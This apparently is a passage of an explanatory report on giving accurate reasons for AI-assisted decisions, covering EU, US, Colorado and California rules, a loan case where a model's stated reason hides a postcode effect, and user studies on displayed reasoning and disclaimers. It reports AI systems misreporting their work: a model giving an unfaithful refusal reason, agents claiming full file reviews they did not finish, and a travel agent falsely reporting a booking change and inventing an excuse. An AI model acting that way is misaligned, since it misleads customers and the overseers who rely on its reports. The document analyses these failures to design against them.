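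Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, but it may still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By analogy, a bank whose staff almost always follow a model's recommendation may still have to explain that recommendation. This is also an inference, because SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies rather than its own staff.

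### Did the Omnibus delay Article 86?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it seems to include decisions that a person makes with a system's help. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation that misstates the system's role probably would not be meaningful, although the article does not contain the words "actually applied".

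The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*). It kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*), but delayed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, until 2 December 2027 (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS).

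Whether that delay covers Article 86 has to be inferred. The Omnibus proposal, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The first reading seems stronger because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The GDPR already covers fully automated refusals, so the second reading would help a lender little with those.

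### Credit refusals in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a creditor's reasons for a refusal to be specific and include the principal ones. A creditor can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes official comments on the regulation. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the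 period was too short.

Lenders often use a standard form that lists common reasons. The CFPB warns in an appendix to the regulation that ticking the closest reason does not comply if the lender actually used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The comments distinguish between scoring systems and decisions based on a person's judgement, and a language model does not fit neatly into either group. In both cases, the reasons must come from the factors that the system scored or the person reviewed. Applying this principle to a language model is an inference, but neither set of comments would let a lender give a reason that the decision did not depend on.

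Under a 2022 CFPB circular, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a creditor could not excuse a failure to comply on the grounds that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its official comments remain in force and contain no exception for opaque models, so the circular's conclusion probably still follows from them, though no current CFPB guidance states it.

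### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. It mentions large language models only in its exceptions. For example, spreadsheets that a person analyses are exempt unless they use such models. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions is exempt if nobody intends or markets it for these decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them.

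A consumer who is refused can ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must not simply accept the system's output and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. A model's stated reason is a poor source for that information, because a false reason could mislead the reviewer as easily as the consumer.

The statute does not explicitly require deployers to give reasons for a refusal, but the proposed rules would. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires the principal reasons "with specificity". If the system inferred something from personal data, the deployer would have to disclose both the inference and the data. This would apply, for example, if a system rejected a job applicant after inferring socioeconomic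 status from employment history and location.

A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not comply with Colorado's draft rules, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*. The law firm Fisher Phillips infers in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply the reasons for individual results.

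These rules could still change. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), expected the final version only shortly before 1 January. Enforcement may also start late. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that a federal court order, requested jointly by the parties to a lawsuit, prevents the Attorney General from starting enforcement for a set period.

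California's regulations cover fewer systems. They apply only if a business of a certain size uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A consumer can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output. If that output includes a written reason, the business may have to disclose it. The reason alone would probably not explain how the system processed the information, though this is an inference.

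### A refusal for "insufficient income"

Suppose a US lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model rejects an applicant who earns $48,000 a year and gives "insufficient income" as its reason. Before sending the rejection letter, staff rerun the application ten times at each of three higher incomes, up to $120,000, and the model rejects it every time. They then restore the original income and change only the ZIP code, and the model approves the application in all ten runs.

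The lender knows that this version of the model would have approved the applicant at her actual income if she had lived at the other postcode. It also knows that raising her income to the levels it tested would not have helped her. It does not know why the postcode mattered. The model may associate the area with missed payments or with the ethnicity of the people who live there, and asking the model would only produce another self-report. The lender also does not know how many other applicants this has affected. To find out, it would need to run paired tests on many applications.

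An income above $120,000 might still have changed the result. In that case, the model's income threshold is much higher for people in one area than in another, and "insufficient income" would leave out the role of area, which is the more important half of the explanation.

The lender would have a weak case if it argued that income was a factor "actually considered" because it was in the application the model read. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and under the comment on scoring systems, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

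| What the letter might say | May the lender say it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income was insufficient" | No | Inference from the CFPB's official comments |
| "You would have qualified with an income of $60,000" | No | The reruns contradict it |
| "Your address played no part" | No | The reruns contradict it |
| "You did not meet our internal standards" | No | The text of Regulation B |
| "The location of your home" | Probably, as a statement of the reason | Inference from the CFPB's official comments |

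The last statement may be accurate, but an accurate notice does not make the refusal lawful. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026) notes that other laws on unintended discrimination, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, remain unchanged.

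Under Colorado's draft rules, this lender would also have to identify anything the model inferred about the applicant from her postcode, but the reruns show only that the postcode mattered.

The safest course is to discard the model's decision and have a trained person assess the application without seeing that decision. The lender can then give the reasons that person actually relied on. Regulation B gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, so there is usually time for this. The lender should also stop using the model for these decisions and re-examine earlier refusals.

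### A design with explicit rules

The lender can avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as monthly income from a payslip. Software or staff check those facts, and a written set of rules that doesn't use the postcode determines the decision.

Some rules may lead to automatic refusal, for example if the applicant has declared bankruptcy. The official comments require the lender to disclose that specific factor, and the software can copy it into the letter. For other applications, the lender can use a scorecard that awards points for each factor. One method the comments accept is to compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 120:

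| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Income | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| Existing debt | 26 | 29 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 21 | None |
| Total | 92 | 123 | |

The principal reason is missed payments. The lender can also calculate what would have changed the result. If a clean payment record earns 40 points, the applicant would have scored 122 and passed. If the highest income earns 50 points, a higher income alone would have brought her only to 108. The EU Court said this kind of information could be enough, and it comes from the same rules that made the decision.

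Explicit rules can still be unfair. For example, giving points for time in a job may disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. But the lender, a regulator or a court can read the rules and test them. A lender that uses explicit rules loses some of the model's ability to weigh unusual circumstances, so it may want a person to review borderline applications.

The design works only if the model supplies facts that someone can check. If the lender also asks it to rate each applicant's "financial reliability" from 1 to 10, the postcode can influence that rating. The scorecard would then correctly list low reliability as the reason for a refusal, but the letter would not show that the rating depended on the postcode.

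## How should a product show reasoning, reasons and confidence to its users?

A good display helps users accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the display has only made the model more persuasive. Researchers test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers, varying what appears beside them, and counting how often people accept the right ones and the wrong ones.

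### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a fictional model's answer to each question before giving their own. The model was right half the time.

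| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. It also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they also saw an explanation.

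*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included the model's written reasoning in a similar test. Five groups of 25 people judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied the subjects at school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

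| Shown with R1's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures suggest this is true of one-sided arguments, but showing the chain of thought did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Showing both sides looks like the best option, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain a difference of 7 points.

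Participants also rated whether each display helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the highest share of positive ratings (83.0%), and the chain of thought got the lowest (56.5%). But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered. A team that asks users which explanation is most helpful could therefore pick the one least connected to the model's reasoning.

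Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. Longer explanations raised these estimates without helping people separate right answers from wrong ones. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence. The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but there is no obvious reason people would respond differently to long explanations from newer ones.

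A display can also affect trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed emotionally supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or no thoughts. Which version they used affected how empathetic they found the chatbot and how much they trusted it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), seeing a picture of a chatbot's internal workings made people trust the chatbot more, but they felt no more able to predict what it would do.

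### Can readers tell which reasoning steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a step in a model's reasoning depends on. They used chains of thought that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones and asked which of the four it depended on.

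Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got half the questions right. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

A question about how far James runs shows why the task is so hard. While working it out, a model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, even though it looks like the obvious source, because the distance was still in the original problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did make a difference, because the model then started on something else.

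This example also suggests a limit to the result. Deleting a sentence can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer, so readers might be better at finding the steps that decided the answer. But they can't reliably tell from a chain of thought which steps led to which, even when every step is easy to follow.

### Sources, contradictions and expressions of doubt

Sources were the most useful addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because they made participants agree more with Theta's right answers and less with its wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had sources and didn't open them. Some of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

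Other research is less encouraging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust text with references even if the references are fabricated or irrelevant. The findings probably differ because Kim and colleagues' sources were all real and relevant. But their participants still felt more confident in their final answers when sources were present, including on questions that Theta got wrong. This is another reason to check citations before showing them.

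Whether a product should show an explanation along with sources depends on how accurate the model is. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would answer correctly more often with sources alone than with both only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would also accept more of the model's wrong answers when shown both, so sources alone may still be better where a mistake would be serious.

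People do notice some contradictions. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. This covers only three questions, but it is a reason not to let a summariser remove a model's contradictions and changes of mind.

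Expressions of doubt also affect people. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, participants' estimates were closer to its real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because most participants didn't know enough to come up with a better one than the model's.

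In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) marked uncertain words in GPT-4o's advice in red. The 400 participants answered logic and estimation questions, saw the advice, and could then change their answers. On the logic questions, people who got bad advice kept their own answer 62% of the time with the highlighting and 44% without it. With the highlighting, they also followed good advice less often (52% compared with 66%), although that drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the highlighting worked partly by making people distrust the model's advice, whether it was good or bad.

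### What current products show

Products differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. DeepSeek R1 provides its full chain of thought, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide summaries, which made some hint tests hard to interpret. Many simple chatbots and automated decisions come with no reasoning.

Agents often include a list of their actions, such as files opened and commands run. This list is a record if the software writes it and a self-report if the model does, but the two may look the same to users.

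Many products also carry a short warning, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Users learn from this that an answer may be wrong, but not that the reasoning shown beside it may differ from what produced the answer. Some companies have dropped their medical disclaimers. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that they may be doing this to win more trust as they compete for users.

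### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it much. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Because the researchers made every case fit both diagnoses, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students reject *bad* advice.

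Bo and colleagues got a better result by ending each piece of advice with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed good advice slightly more often (71% compared with 66%) and resisted bad advice more often (56% compared with 44%). The ratio combining these two rates improved, but this was the only one of twelve such comparisons that was statistically significant at the 5% level, so it may have been luck. The reminder had no clear effect on this ratio in the estimation task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time, and their participants saw it on only four questions.

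More detailed warnings can lower users' trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants cards about the risks of using language models for health information, while others saw only a generic disclaimer. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate amount, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. But people felt no more confident about when to rely on a model. The study didn't measure whether they used models differently. It also can't show what the generic disclaimer does by itself, because every group saw some kind of warning.

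Doubt doesn't always lead people to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 77 people worked with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too heavily sometimes hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. A disclaimer may help a little in some tasks, but a product can't rely on it to make people check. For high-stakes uses, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) also recommends audit trails and review processes.

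### Six rules for a display

These rules are inferences from the findings beside them. No study has tested the exact wording.

| Rule | What the user might see | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep recorded actions apart from generated text | A separate panel, filled in by the software: "Opened 3 of 5 files" | Agents claimed a full review in about half of their incomplete file reviews |
| Label a reasoning summary as a summary | "AI-written summary. It may omit things that influenced the answer." | People found an argument by another model the most helpful guide to how R1 reached its answer (Palod and colleagues) |
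| Write "because" only if someone has tested the cause | "Facts that support this decision" | In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people took ChatGPT's responses as a partly faithful account of how it reached its answers |
| Show confidence only where the team has measured it | "Staff found 80% of answers with this score correct" | Changing the wording from "not sure" to "sure" raised people's estimates of accuracy (Steyvers and colleagues) |
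| Put the means of checking beside the claim | The relevant sentence from the source, with a link | Most participants never opened a source (Kim and colleagues) |
| Keep explanations short and include the case against | One reason for the answer and the best reason to doubt it | Length raised confidence but not discernment (Steyvers and colleagues), and two-sided arguments may help (Palod and colleagues) |

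The confidence rule matters because a model that writes "I'm sure" will raise a user's confidence just as much when it is guessing. If the team has no measurements for a type of question, the product should leave out the confidence figure and tell the model not to add its own.

A team can test a new display by showing it with answers the team already knows to be right or wrong. The team should report how often people accept the right answers separately from how often they accept the wrong ones, since a single average can rise just because people accept everything.

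### Rewriting an apology

Suppose a travel company's agent tells a customer that it has moved her flight to 14 May. She finds that the booking hasn't changed and complains. The agent replies:

> I'm so sorry! I was rushing and misread your dates. I've fixed it now, and I'm 95% sure your flight is on 14 May. I'll be more careful next time.

The company's log shows that the agent sent the right date both times and that the airline's system rejected both requests. A better message would be:

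> **Your flight is still on 12 May.** We're sorry we told you it had moved.
>
> The airline rejected the change at 14:02 and again at 14:20. It gave this reason: "Fare does not allow changes."
>
> We don't yet know why our assistant told you the change had worked.
>
> *View your booking* | *Talk to a person*

The new message starts with the date because that is what the customer most needs to know, and the software can read it from the booking system. The date replaces both "I've fixed it now" and "95% sure". A confidence figure makes no sense for a fact the company can look up.

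The message now cites the rejected requests instead of the explanation about rushing and misreading. The log contradicts the misreading, and nobody could check whether the agent was rushing. The log shows why the booking didn't change but not why the agent reported success, so the message gives no reason for that report.

The apology now comes from the company and covers only the false message, which the company can confirm. The promise to be more careful is gone because it wouldn't affect how the model handles the next customer. The two links let her check the date herself or get help from someone who can look into other options.

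The software should fill in the date, times and rejection reason from its records. If the model writes the whole message after reading the log, it could still get one of them wrong, and the customer couldn't tell from the wording.
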